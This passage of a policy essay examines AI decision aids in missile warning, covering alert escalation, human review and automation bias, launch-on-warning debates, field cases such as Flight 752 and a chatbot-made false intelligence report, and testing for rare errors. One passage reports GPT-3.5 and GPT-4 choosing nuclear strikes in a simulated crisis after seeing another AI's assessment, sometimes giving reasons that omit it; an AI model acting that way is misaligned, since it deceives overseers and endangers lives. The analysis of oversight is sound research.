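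A poll confirms that people have received the message. If each command post also read back the number of missiles on its own display, the poll could reveal that they had received different messages. This check would probably have exposed the fault of June 1980 in the first round. Under the instruction, crews should expect no response from some users, "particularly during real world events", so nobody should treat silence as agreement or as proof that a post has been lost.

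In peacetime, a theater operator must take two actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. This requirement guards against slips but offers little protection against a mistaken belief, because the same operator takes both actions and will press again if convinced by a false reading. Hayes notes that this is different from the two-person rule, which requires a second person to take part.

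When a site commander drops the second action in a crisis, the crew saves perhaps one second per report, which adds up when reporting dozens of missiles in a barrage. But the commander also accepts more accidental reports at a time when tired crews are most likely to make them. This trade is reasonable in a theater, where a false report usually only sends people to shelter for a few minutes.

Sending a report with a single action makes much less sense when the report could reach the president. Strategic reports should always require two actions, and the second should take some thought, such as selecting the launch area again. Permission to use one action should expire after a few hours unless the commander renews it, so that a wartime shortcut does not become a habit.

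A message canceling a report should identify which report it withdraws, any threat that remains, and which measures to reverse. If a crew has reported one missile twice under different track numbers, for example, the instruction requires the crew to cancel one message and then confirm by voice that the missile is real. A cancellation that said only "false report" could lead people to leave their shelters. The cancellation must reach everyone who received the alert, including people who left the call, and it needs the same protection against forgery as the alert, since an enemy would gain from canceling a real warning.

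A crew that shuts off a faulty channel also stops any true warnings it would have carried, and others could mistake the silence for a sign that there is no attack. The crew should announce the shutdown immediately and report by voice until the channel is working again.

### The costs of too many alerts and too few

People who receive too many alerts stop reading them. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67 percent of them. In hospitals, between 85 and 99.4 percent of alarms are invalid, so staff respond more slowly to real emergencies. Warning crews face a similar problem. Senior officials receive far fewer alerts, but each one interrupts them, and after a dozen false calls in the night, a president's aide could learn to wait before waking anyone.

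Escalating too little leaves a decision with someone who lacks the information to make it, as happened to Lieutenant Tyler at Pearl Harbor. It also leaves less time for the people who are told later. If a crew does not report an event until minute seven, the president loses three of the minutes Blair's schedule allows for notification and briefing.

The right balance depends on how busy the reviewers are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study software that can answer a question itself or send it to an expert with a queue. They prove that the software should send the question when:

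**chance of a machine error × cost of that error > cost of a review + cost of the extra delay**

Suppose an error counts as 100 units of harm, a review as 2, and each minute of waiting as 1, and an officer reviews one case a minute. If no cases are waiting, the software should send the officer any case it has more than a 2 percent chance of getting wrong. If ten cases are waiting, the threshold rises to 12 percent, without counting the delay to later arrivals.

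In this model, every error is equally bad. But missing an attack is much worse than misfiling a rocket test, so a possible attack should pass the limit however long the queue is, and go to the front. The rule is more useful for deciding which routine events to hold back. If the officer cannot reach a case in the time left, the aid should alert a deputy instead.

Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right, but real officers make mistakes and get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates reviewers whose accuracy declines as they review more cases. In the simulation, only the cases that software sends to a person add to fatigue, so each unnecessary alert makes the reviewer slightly worse at judging the next one.

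Software that decides a case without an expert also usually gets no feedback on whether it was right. In the model, the correct answer appears only after an expert has reviewed the case, so overconfidence on one kind of question may never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues have the software use a worst-case estimate of its own accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Conklin and colleagues, who propose a system for submarine crews, would store every alert the software handles alone and regularly make people review a sample. Both safeguards would suit a warning aid.

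The software in the submarine proposal also adjusts the flow of alerts to the crew's workload, which it estimates from conditions such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the crew is busy, it holds back only low-value alerts. When the submarine is more exposed to a cyberattack, it passes on more alerts. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, but a warning aid also needs to distinguish workload from the risk of attack, because a crisis raises both at once.

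### Flight 752: no answer from above

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after takeoff, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The times below come from *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, and may be off by three seconds.

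| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator detects the airliner on radar |
| 25 | He reports it to the coordination center, but the message does not get through |
| 45 | He fires a missile |
| 63 | The missile's fuse activates near the aircraft |
| 75 | He fires a second missile |

The unit's crew had misaligned its radar by 107 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. Iranian procedures set a sound default by forbidding operators to fire when they could not reach the center and had no order to fire, but this operator fired anyway.

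General Amirali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said on state television that the operator had "10 seconds to decide" and could not get through because of jamming or a busy network. According to AFP's *In the words of a general* (2020), he added that units had heard several times that cruise missiles were on the way. In the official timeline, the operator had longer, 20 seconds after the failed message.

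*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) found no evidence of jamming. It concluded that if communications did fail, an overloaded network or command post was a more likely cause. It also noted that an outage should have affected other units, but Iran has not reported that any were affected. Only Iran has the full records, so its claim that the call failed remains unverified.

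If the timeline is right, more than half of the 45 seconds passed before the operator tried to report. An aid that sent the track automatically would have given the center more than twice as long to answer. But automatic messages from every unit could clog a busy network, so the aid should give priority to any target that an operator is preparing to engage. Each unit also needs a second communication line, and the Canadian investigators found no explanation of why this one apparently had none.

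Some of the missing information could have reached the unit in advance. Iran's military had cleared the flight to start its engines about 20 minutes before the first missile. A list of cleared flights, stored at the unit, would have been available even if all its communication lines had failed. The list could also have exposed the radar's misalignment. Nine other flights had left the airport that day, and if the radar was running, as the investigators believe, each would have appeared in the wrong place.

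Missile experts told the investigators that even after the launch, the operator could probably have stopped the missile from hitting by ending its radar guidance. A center that misses a call should therefore keep trying to reach the unit, because an answer ten seconds late might still save the aircraft.

A lock that prevented firing without a code from the center would have enforced the rule. It would also have let an enemy disable the unit by jamming its communications. That risk is worth taking beside an open civilian airport, but less clearly so at a remote base. Closing the airspace would have avoided most of the dilemma.

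### The argument over launch on warning

At the highest level, the president may have to decide whether to launch on warning. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials argued about this option from the late 1950s onward.

Supporters of launch on warning defended it mainly as a deterrent. In 1970 Harold Brown, the future defense secretary, argued that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive", since the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. Officials at a 1975 White House meeting wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. On that view, the option has value even if no president intends to use it.

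In 1968 Strategic Air Command also worried that Soviet submarines could explode warheads above the missile fields and stop the American missiles from taking off. Its planners thought firing on warning was the best military response but politically unacceptable.

Opponents of launching under attack first pointed to false alarms. A White House analyst reported early in the Nixon administration that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and that a planned satellite might produce one false alarm a year. In 1979, Colonel Odom added the military objection that the launch-under-attack plan aimed largely at Soviet silos, which would already be empty, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike.

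Others objected to the pressure on the president. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Even a decision that fast might have come too late. A 1981 report found that submarine-launched missiles could hit the command system three and a half minutes after breaking the surface, too soon for any combination of equipment and procedures to get an order out.

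The deterrence argument for being able to launch under attack depends on what an enemy believes beforehand, while most of the objections concern what happens if a president actually launches. A government can therefore accept both by keeping the ability to launch, leaving its intentions unclear, and planning to wait. A 1975 RAND study came close to this position. It favored developing the capability for deterrence but not a commitment to use it, on the grounds that the silo missiles were not important enough to justify one.

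The weakness of this compromise is that the option remains available during a false alarm. Falcone and colleagues argue that its existence alone pressures the president to act quickly. They also cite simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles survive a Russian first strike, which would weaken the main reason for haste. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, criticized the posture, but neither ended it.

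The design of an aid can favor one side of this argument but cannot settle it. If the aid presents launch as the expected response to a high-confidence warning, or minute 17 as the end of all options, it brings a policy that only allows launch closer to one that launches by default.

### Delaying the order to retaliate

Falcone and colleagues favor a different posture, "decide under attack", which James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, proposed. After a warning, the president could order a strike that takes effect later. If the warning proves false, the president cancels it. If an attack kills the president or cuts communications, the order stands and the forces retaliate.

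The president would still have to act within minutes, but the order could be undone, so retaliation would no longer depend on certainty in the first half hour. Falcone and colleagues argue that this would also deter an enemy who hoped to leave the president too confused to respond by combining a real attack with a cyberattack.

They acknowledge that an enemy, or a terrorist group hoping to start a war between others, could fake a convincing attack on several systems, wait for the delayed order, and then block the cancellation. They reply that the delay gives officials time to find the deception, and that other means of communication would survive because no real attack had taken place.

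That reply is reasonable for bases on land but weaker for submarines, which may be out of contact when they run deep and limit their transmissions. The underlying problem is that a delayed order makes launching the default if doubt remains, when the safe default is not to launch. Once the president has given the order, the launch goes ahead unless a message cancelling it gets through, so a broken radio link could be enough to start a war.

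Requiring a second message to confirm the order would prevent this, but an enemy could then stop retaliation by killing the president before the message went out. It would be better for the order to take effect only if sensors confirm nuclear explosions on American territory, and to lapse if none occur by a set time. Falcone and colleagues mention confirmed impacts and agreement among more sensors as kinds of evidence to wait for. Impacts are much the safer trigger, as they are for automated retaliation.

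A government that waited would lose some silo missiles in a real attack. Its explosion sensors and its links to the forces would have to survive the attack, and it would need to spend money on those links. It would gain time to investigate a warning without giving up the ability to retaliate.

### When protective steps look like preparations

The ladder relies heavily on reversible measures, but reversing one does not erase its effect on an adversary who has seen it. The National Security Archive's editors write of a 1971 White House discussion of vulnerable silos that raising alert levels to keep the missiles ready could have increased anxiety in the Kremlin, and with it the risk of war.

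NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983, which rehearsed preparations for nuclear war, is the most debated example. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a case study but notes that historians disagree about it. One book says the exercise almost triggered nuclear war, while a later article calls it "The War Scare that Wasn't". Because of this disagreement, the case cannot show how large the danger of misreading is, though the danger is plausible either way.

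Measures differ in how visible they are. Calling a sensor site reveals nothing. Starting engines may be visible to a satellite or to someone near the base, and a bomber takeoff is hard to hide. Takeoffs also reduce readiness, since the aircraft must land and refuel. Even so, Reagan's 1981 directive required the United States to be prepared to launch its bombers on warning, because bombers can be recalled. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president who doubts a warning could ready the missiles and submarines but keep the bombers on the ground, to limit the risk of escalation.

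A visible measure can also corrupt the aid's evidence. Suppose American bombers take off on a false alarm and Russia puts its forces on alert in response. The aid might count the Russian alert as a new sign of attack, although the takeoff caused it. If Russia would have reacted that way whether or not it planned to attack, its alert has a likelihood ratio close to one. The aid should keep a record of its own side's visible measures and flag any foreign activity that follows them.

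Governments could reduce the danger by explaining some of their procedures to each other, as Hayes recommends. A Russian officer who knew that American crews start their engines for unexplained satellite readings would have less reason to interpret this as preparation for a first strike. But an enemy with the same knowledge could disguise real preparations as a routine alert, or provoke false alarms to study the response. Governments could share the general meaning of each alert level, and the rule that none of them leads automatically to a launch, while keeping the thresholds secret.

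## Checking whether human review catches the machine's errors

The escalation ladder requires human review before every serious step. This review protects against the aid's mistakes only if reviewers reject false alarms more often than real ones. A reviewer who approves 95 percent of all alarms, real or false, does nothing to separate them and rejects one real warning in 20. If the reviewer instead approves 95 percent of real alarms but only 10 percent of false ones, the review removes nine out of ten false alarms while losing the same share of real warnings. A government must measure both approval rates to know which kind of reviewer it has.

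### The person as a second detector

In 1985 Robert Sorkin and David Woods modeled an automatic alarm and the person monitoring it as two detectors in a row. The person decides by comparing evidence with a threshold, and should adjust that threshold according to whether the alarm has sounded.

The likelihood-ratio rule gives the amount by which the person should change how much evidence they require. Take the earlier aid that catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.01 percent of harmless events. Its alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900, so the person should accept evidence 9,900 times weaker than before. If it gives no alarm, the odds fall by a factor of about 100, and the person should require evidence 100 times stronger.

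The table applies this to a reviewer who has separate data and a d' of 3 and is deciding whether to alert the command posts. A miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. As before, there are 1,500 events a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack, and a crisis multiplies the base rate by 1,000.

| Aid's output | Attacks the person accepts, ordinary day | Harmless events accepted, ordinary day | Attacks accepted, crisis | Harmless events accepted, crisis |
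|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4% | Practically none | 72% | 0.8% |
| Alarm | 91% | 5% | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| Silence | 0.06% | Practically none | 17% | 0.004% |

On an ordinary day, human review of the aid's alarms is well worth doing. It reduces false alarms from one every six or seven years to about one every 130 years, and raises the chance that an accepted alarm is real from 0.7 percent to about 11 percent. But it also lowers the share of attacks caught from 99 percent to 90 percent.

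In a crisis, the same reviewer with the same data approves three out of four false alarms. These approvals are reasonable because the aid's alarm already implies an 87 percent chance of attack, and alerting the command posts requires a chance of only about 1 percent. Agreeing with a machine is therefore automation bias only when the reviewer gives its output more weight than its record deserves. If the decision were a nuclear launch, and a mistaken launch were 1,000 times worse than failing to launch in time, this reviewer should approve fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms, even in the crisis.

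Sorkin and Woods concluded that the best threshold for the aid alone is usually not the best one for the aid and reviewer together. A skilled reviewer with time to spare can remove extra false alarms, which favors a lower threshold. But a lower threshold sends the reviewer more cases, which leaves less time for each and reduces the reviewer's sensitivity. Engineers who set the threshold before measuring how well reviewers perform will probably set it wrong.

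### When the reviewer sees only the aid's output

If the reviewer's screen shows only the alarm, the reviewer cannot tell a false alarm from a real one, and can only approve them all, reject them all or pick at random. If the screen also shows a confidence score, the reviewer can reject every alarm that scores below 90, but this only raises the aid's threshold, which the engineers could have done in software. The reviewer and the aid together stay on the aid's own ROC curve, with the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

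Many real cases lie in between, because the reviewer's data share some of the aid's faults. If one in five of the aid's false alarms has a cause that also misleads the reviewer, such as a corrupted feed that both use, the pair gives a false alarm about every 28 years instead of every 130. Better training cannot do much about this, because even a reviewer who caught all the other false alarms would let one through about every 33 years.

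Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected Hamas members, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what human review contributes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the Gaza war, although it made errors as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide is likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders' choice of confidence threshold was the most important decision, and outsiders should focus their questions on it.

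### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in an aid. Compliance is acting when it raises an alarm, and reliance is relaxing when it stays quiet. Compliance can lead to an error of commission, in which the person acts on wrong output. Reliance can lead to an error of omission, in which the person fails to act because no alert came.

Trust in the aid's alarms and trust in its silence should weaken in response to different faults. If the aid's false-alarm rate rises tenfold, an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by only 990. The reviewer in the table should then accept 72 percent of the real attacks the aid flags on an ordinary day, down from 91 percent, while silence remains almost exactly as reliable as before. If the miss rate rises tenfold instead, an alarm loses little of its value, but silence divides the odds by ten instead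 of 100.

So it is rational for people to pay somewhat less attention to an alarm that is often wrong, and a designer cannot train them out of this without improving the alarm. People may also ignore an alarm much more than the arithmetic justifies, as someone did on the American warship in 1987 by switching the sound off.

Crews' trust in the aid's silence is harder to correct than their trust in its alarms. They find out within minutes that an alarm was false, so they learn how often alarms are wrong. But no attack came during decades of quiet shifts, so the aid's silence was correct, and it would have been correct even if the aid could not detect an attack.

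*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency medical crews, cites research showing that people who passively monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. Warning crews could counter this loss of skill by classifying some routine launches without the aid's help.

### Cadets, civilians and a wrong answer

The best direct evidence on military users comes from Kahn and her coauthors. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

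Each person used the taper of an aircraft's wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to look and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, then usually saw a recommendation from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The survey also described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

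In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

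The study also found a great deal of distrust. In both groups, people did not follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Although the cadets were more resistant to bad advice, they were no more willing to take good advice on this measure.

The 45 percent figure probably overstates the problem, however. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. Kahn and colleagues report 1,592. The cadets' total also matches the number of all such trials. The figure therefore seems to include people who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that someone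 who keeps an answer may be confident in it.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system ought to be more reliable. In this experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the label nearly doubled how often cadets changed their answers even though it did not reflect any difference in reliability. This is a reason to be strict about who may attach such a label to a warning aid.

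The reason the cadets did better is unclear. They scored 77 percent in practice, while the public scored 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The gap in following bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and training, and three years of AI news separated the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cadets' training was responsible.

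The test also differs from warning duty in how often the advice is right, which could matter more than the differences above. Advice in the test was wrong half the time on a two-way choice, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. A real aid would be right on nearly every routine event, and that is when people check least. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids of constantly high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people could correct an answer only when advice appeared.

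### A false warning about North Korea

A smaller experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, is closer to nuclear warning. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the researcher had written, but that they believed came from an AI reading the same indicators.

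After each of the first four crises, participants learned what North Korea had done. The AI's assessments were sound every time for one group, but for another it once gave an absurdly high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
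|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with four sound assessments | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

Giving the AI a good record over only four cases more than tripled the rate at which participants launched a nuclear war over a false warning. Participants could see all the data the AI supposedly used, but this did not protect them. They had about four seconds per indicator, which left no time to think.

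These percentages represent 11 of the 35 people with the reliable AI, three of the 34 with no AI and four of the 44 with the AI that had failed. If a few people had chosen differently, the result would have changed considerably. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and nobody's career or country was at stake. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so the effect may be deference to any adviser with a good record. This is still the most relevant result available on fast decisions about nuclear warnings, and it points to a large effect.

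### Groups and selective trust

A president will hear a warning with advisers present, and a group may treat a machine's advice differently from one person working alone. The European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future leaders concerned with security, ran a crisis simulation on this question. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes three rounds of the same nuclear crisis. The first had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruptions and misinformation made with AI. The third also added software that flagged moments when bias might enter the discussion, without recommending anything.

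Participants trusted the AI when its output matched their own view. "It confirmed what we were already thinking", one said. When the output differed from their view, groups were more likely to set it aside than to look into it, and few recalled asking what assumptions were behind it or how they would notice an error. The same group could therefore trust the AI too much in one case and dismiss its output in another.

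Reviewers who trust the aid only when it agrees with them do worse than reviewers who consistently trust it too much or too little. If fear has already convinced the participants in a conference that an attack is likely, they will find a correct output of "cannot determine" unhelpful and see a false alarm as independent confirmation. The aid then makes them more confident whichever way they already leaned, without correcting their errors.

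This evidence is participants' own accounts of their experience, which are a weak guide to how the AI affected their choices. The groups also went through the rounds in the same order, with the same crisis, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice instead of the bias warnings. The simulation is more useful for suggesting what to measure than for showing that the warnings work.

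### What time pressure does

Hou and her coauthors interviewed 25 emergency clinicians about AI. The earlier research they survey found that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have little time to look at a situation before the suggestion appears. It also found that people evaluate the suggestion better and follow it less blindly if they have enough time after seeing it.

If the same holds for warning crews, a designer can use spare seconds before or after the software shows its assessment. Faster software leaves the crew more time afterward, but it may reduce the time before, since an assessment that arrives with the first sensor reading gives the crew no chance to look at the data for themselves first.

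Hou and colleagues also describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. A call to the sensor site should therefore be a drilled step with a set time. A general instruction to "think critically about the output" relies on the abilities that stress reduces most.

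### Three field cases

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of distrust, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, with a civilian transponder code. Crew members, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported a descending aircraft with a military code. The crew introduced the error, but they seem to have done so by misreading correct data because they expected an attack, not by weighing the machine's judgment and overruling it.

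On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard. On April 2 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the software, and that this battery lacked the communications links that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew therefore had almost nothing to check the classification against. The inquiry also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had held their fire.

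The third case involves a chatbot and much more time. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during that spring's war with Iran, because an intelligence report wrongly placed parts for a nuclear weapons program aboard. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which first reported the incident, relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

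According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. The familiar format apparently made the finding look like ordinary, vetted intelligence. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

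Officials caught the problem when armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's text, reproduced in part in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), they looked further into the report and found "only just before the planned operation" that AI had helped to generate it. That wording suggests that at least some of the people acting on the report had not known.

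Nobody has said publicly what made the officials look again, and Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how the error came to light. The officials may have been doing a routine check before a boarding, or someone may have happened to have doubts about the cargo. A routine check would probably catch the next such error, but relying on someone to have doubts might not. CNN also reported that the military has no single standard for verifying information generated by AI.

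Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident" and harder to see the source. Her point fits the case of the ship better than blind faith in machines does, because the officers who received the report had a document in the usual format and no machine output to distrust. The review that worked went back to the underlying intelligence.

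Planning a boarding left time for that kind of review. A nuclear warning would reach the president long before anyone could reconstruct an analyst's conversation with a chatbot, so the warning has to include a record of where its information came from.

### Which remedies have evidence

Four remedies come up often. They differ greatly in whether anyone has tried them at the speed of a missile warning.

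| Remedy | Fastest relevant evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the advice | 7 to 10 seconds, in the aircraft test | Whether judging first caused the low error rate |
| Check independent data | Minutes, in the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 | How reliably crews do it, in a controlled experiment |
| Train on seeded errors | 105 seconds, in the North Korea experiment | Whether people would then dismiss a true alarm |
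| Assign a skeptic | None at these speeds | Nearly everything |

Everyone in the aircraft test gave an answer before seeing the advice, and most people resisted bad advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the test can't establish whether answering first helped. Research on giving people time to look before they see advice provides some indirect evidence that it does.

A warning aid could flag an event, show the separate sensor readings for 15 seconds and only then display its own assessment. This would use about a twelfth of the three minutes available before the first report. The crew would still know that the aid had flagged something, so their judgment would not be fully independent. The system would also record what the crew thought before and after seeing the assessment. Over thousands of routine events, those records would show whether the aid was making the crew's judgments more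 accurate. The danger is that people who commit to an answer before seeing the assessment may then defend it.

**Independent data** is the strongest remedy under the detection model, and the officers of 1980 and Petrov had it. Its absence also explains why a third of one group in the North Korea experiment still launched despite having all the data. They were looking at the same 25 indicators that the AI had supposedly read, and had too little time to read them as thoroughly. A phone call reporting that the radar has detected nothing is short and adds information that the aid's output does not contain.

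Having the software check itself is a poor substitute. Keating describes a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people on the first day of the war, probably because of outdated data in the targeting system. Palantir, the company behind the military's Maven software, responded with upgrades that make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This could catch a record that the system can identify as old, but it won't reveal that a building has changed use if no newer record exists.

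The evidence is most encouraging for seeded errors. After participants had seen the AI fail once, they launched at almost the same rate as people with no AI. The training took one scenario and worked at a realistic speed.

But the fifth crisis was always a false warning, so the experiment could not show whether the same people would have ignored the AI during a real attack. A crew that ignored everything the AI said would have scored just as well. The experiment also measured the effect after only minutes, while a warning crew might go years between a drill and an alarm. If every drill alarm were false, crews would learn to dismiss alarms, so drills should also include correct alarms that look doubtful and attacks that the aid misses. Crews would then practice resisting bad advice, accepting good advice and noticing when the aid has missed an attack.

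One member of the crew could be assigned to argue that the alarm is false. Participants in the European Leadership Network's simulation said that people who spoke confidently gained authority, and that it felt socially difficult to reopen a provisional agreement. They wanted settings where the rules allow for doubt. An officer whose role is to object would find it easier to do so.

None of this amounts to a test, and a debate takes time that a crew may not have. The skeptic also needs separate data, since an officer who argues from the aid's own output can only guess. The skeptic might just ask a few drilled questions, such as which sensor has not reported, whether a test is under way, and what harmless cause would produce the same warning. A person who objects to every alarm will soon be ignored, so the skeptic should also have to say when the questions turn up no reason for doubt.

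A government might consider giving this role to a second AI, but the first AI's assessment could sway it. In the North Korea experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, went through the same crises ten times per condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched when it had no AI assessment. When the assessment came from an AI that had been right before, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave reasons that did not mention the assessment. A model meant to check another should receive the sensor data without the first model's conclusion.

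Explanations from the aid are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that designs work best when they make people verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

For strategic warning, a sensible approach is to have the crew look briefly at the readings before the aid's assessment appears, call a separate source using a drilled procedure, and practice regularly with an aid that is sometimes wrong. The look and the call could fit into three minutes, though nobody has shown publicly that a tired crew can do both in that time.

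A theater crew with ten seconds can check much less. The aircraft test suggests that people can make a simple visual check that quickly, but a radar track seldom shows anything as clear as the shape of a wing. Most of the useful review has to happen before the engagement, when officers can decide where the software may classify a track as hostile, confirm that links to other units work and check that known friendly aircraft appear correctly on the display. Unless a crew has separate evidence and time to use it, commanders should not count the final button press as protection against software mistakes, though it may settle who is responsible.

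## Testing an aid for an event that may never happen

If commanders cannot rely on crews to catch an aid's mistakes, they need to know how often it makes them. In strategic warning, ordinary testing cannot establish this, because the acceptable error rates are too low and attacks are too rare.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an aid has examined n harmless events without a false alarm. If each event has the same chance p of causing one, independently of the others, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a record this good would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a simple rule, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3:

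**95% upper bound on the error rate after n clean cases ≈ 3/n**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The rule works when n is above 30.

| Claim to support | Clean cases needed | At 1,500 events a year | At 78,000 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
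| Fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 events | 30,000 | 20 years | 5 months |
| Fewer than one false alarm in a million events | 3 million | 2,000 years | 38 years |
| Fewer than one miss in 100 attacks | 300 attacks | No attacks to test on | No attacks to test on |

The last column uses the Space Force's count of about 6,500 potential missile events a month. Archived data could shorten the wait, but the test is harder to pass than it appears from the table. An aid with a true false-alarm rate of exactly one in a million would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3 million cases without a false alarm. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 million.

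The cases must also be independent. A satellite may detect the same sunlit bank of cloud hundreds of times in an afternoon, and engineers learn little more from those detections than from one. Hardware faults depend more on time than on the number of events, so the bound on their rate is three divided by the number of years the system has run without a false alarm. After one such year, engineers still cannot rule out a rate of three a year.

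Multiplying two sensors' false-alarm rates gives the rate at which both raise a false alarm together only if no shared fault sets off both. A vendor might use just 3,000 cases without a false alarm to show that each sensor's rate is below one in 1,000, then multiply the rates to claim a combined rate below one in a million. But proving by testing alone that a shared fault occurs less than once in a million events would again take 3 million cases.

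Testing for misses is even harder, because nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear missile attack. Evidence can be thin even for single missiles. If the trial of the Space Force's track filter included about 80 real events, the filter could still lose nearly 4 percent of real events, even though it lost none in the trial. Theater warning is much easier to test, since a regional war can produce 300 real launches in a day or two.

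Cazares advises testing a detector on items like those it will encounter in use. Developers of a warning aid can't follow this advice, because a realistic mix would contain no attacks. The earlier aid had a 99 percent hit rate and a 0.01 percent false-alarm rate. If half the test cases were attacks, 99.99 percent of its alarms would be real, compared with 0.7 percent on an ordinary day. Testers should therefore report the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and calculate the share of real alarms separately using a realistic base rate.

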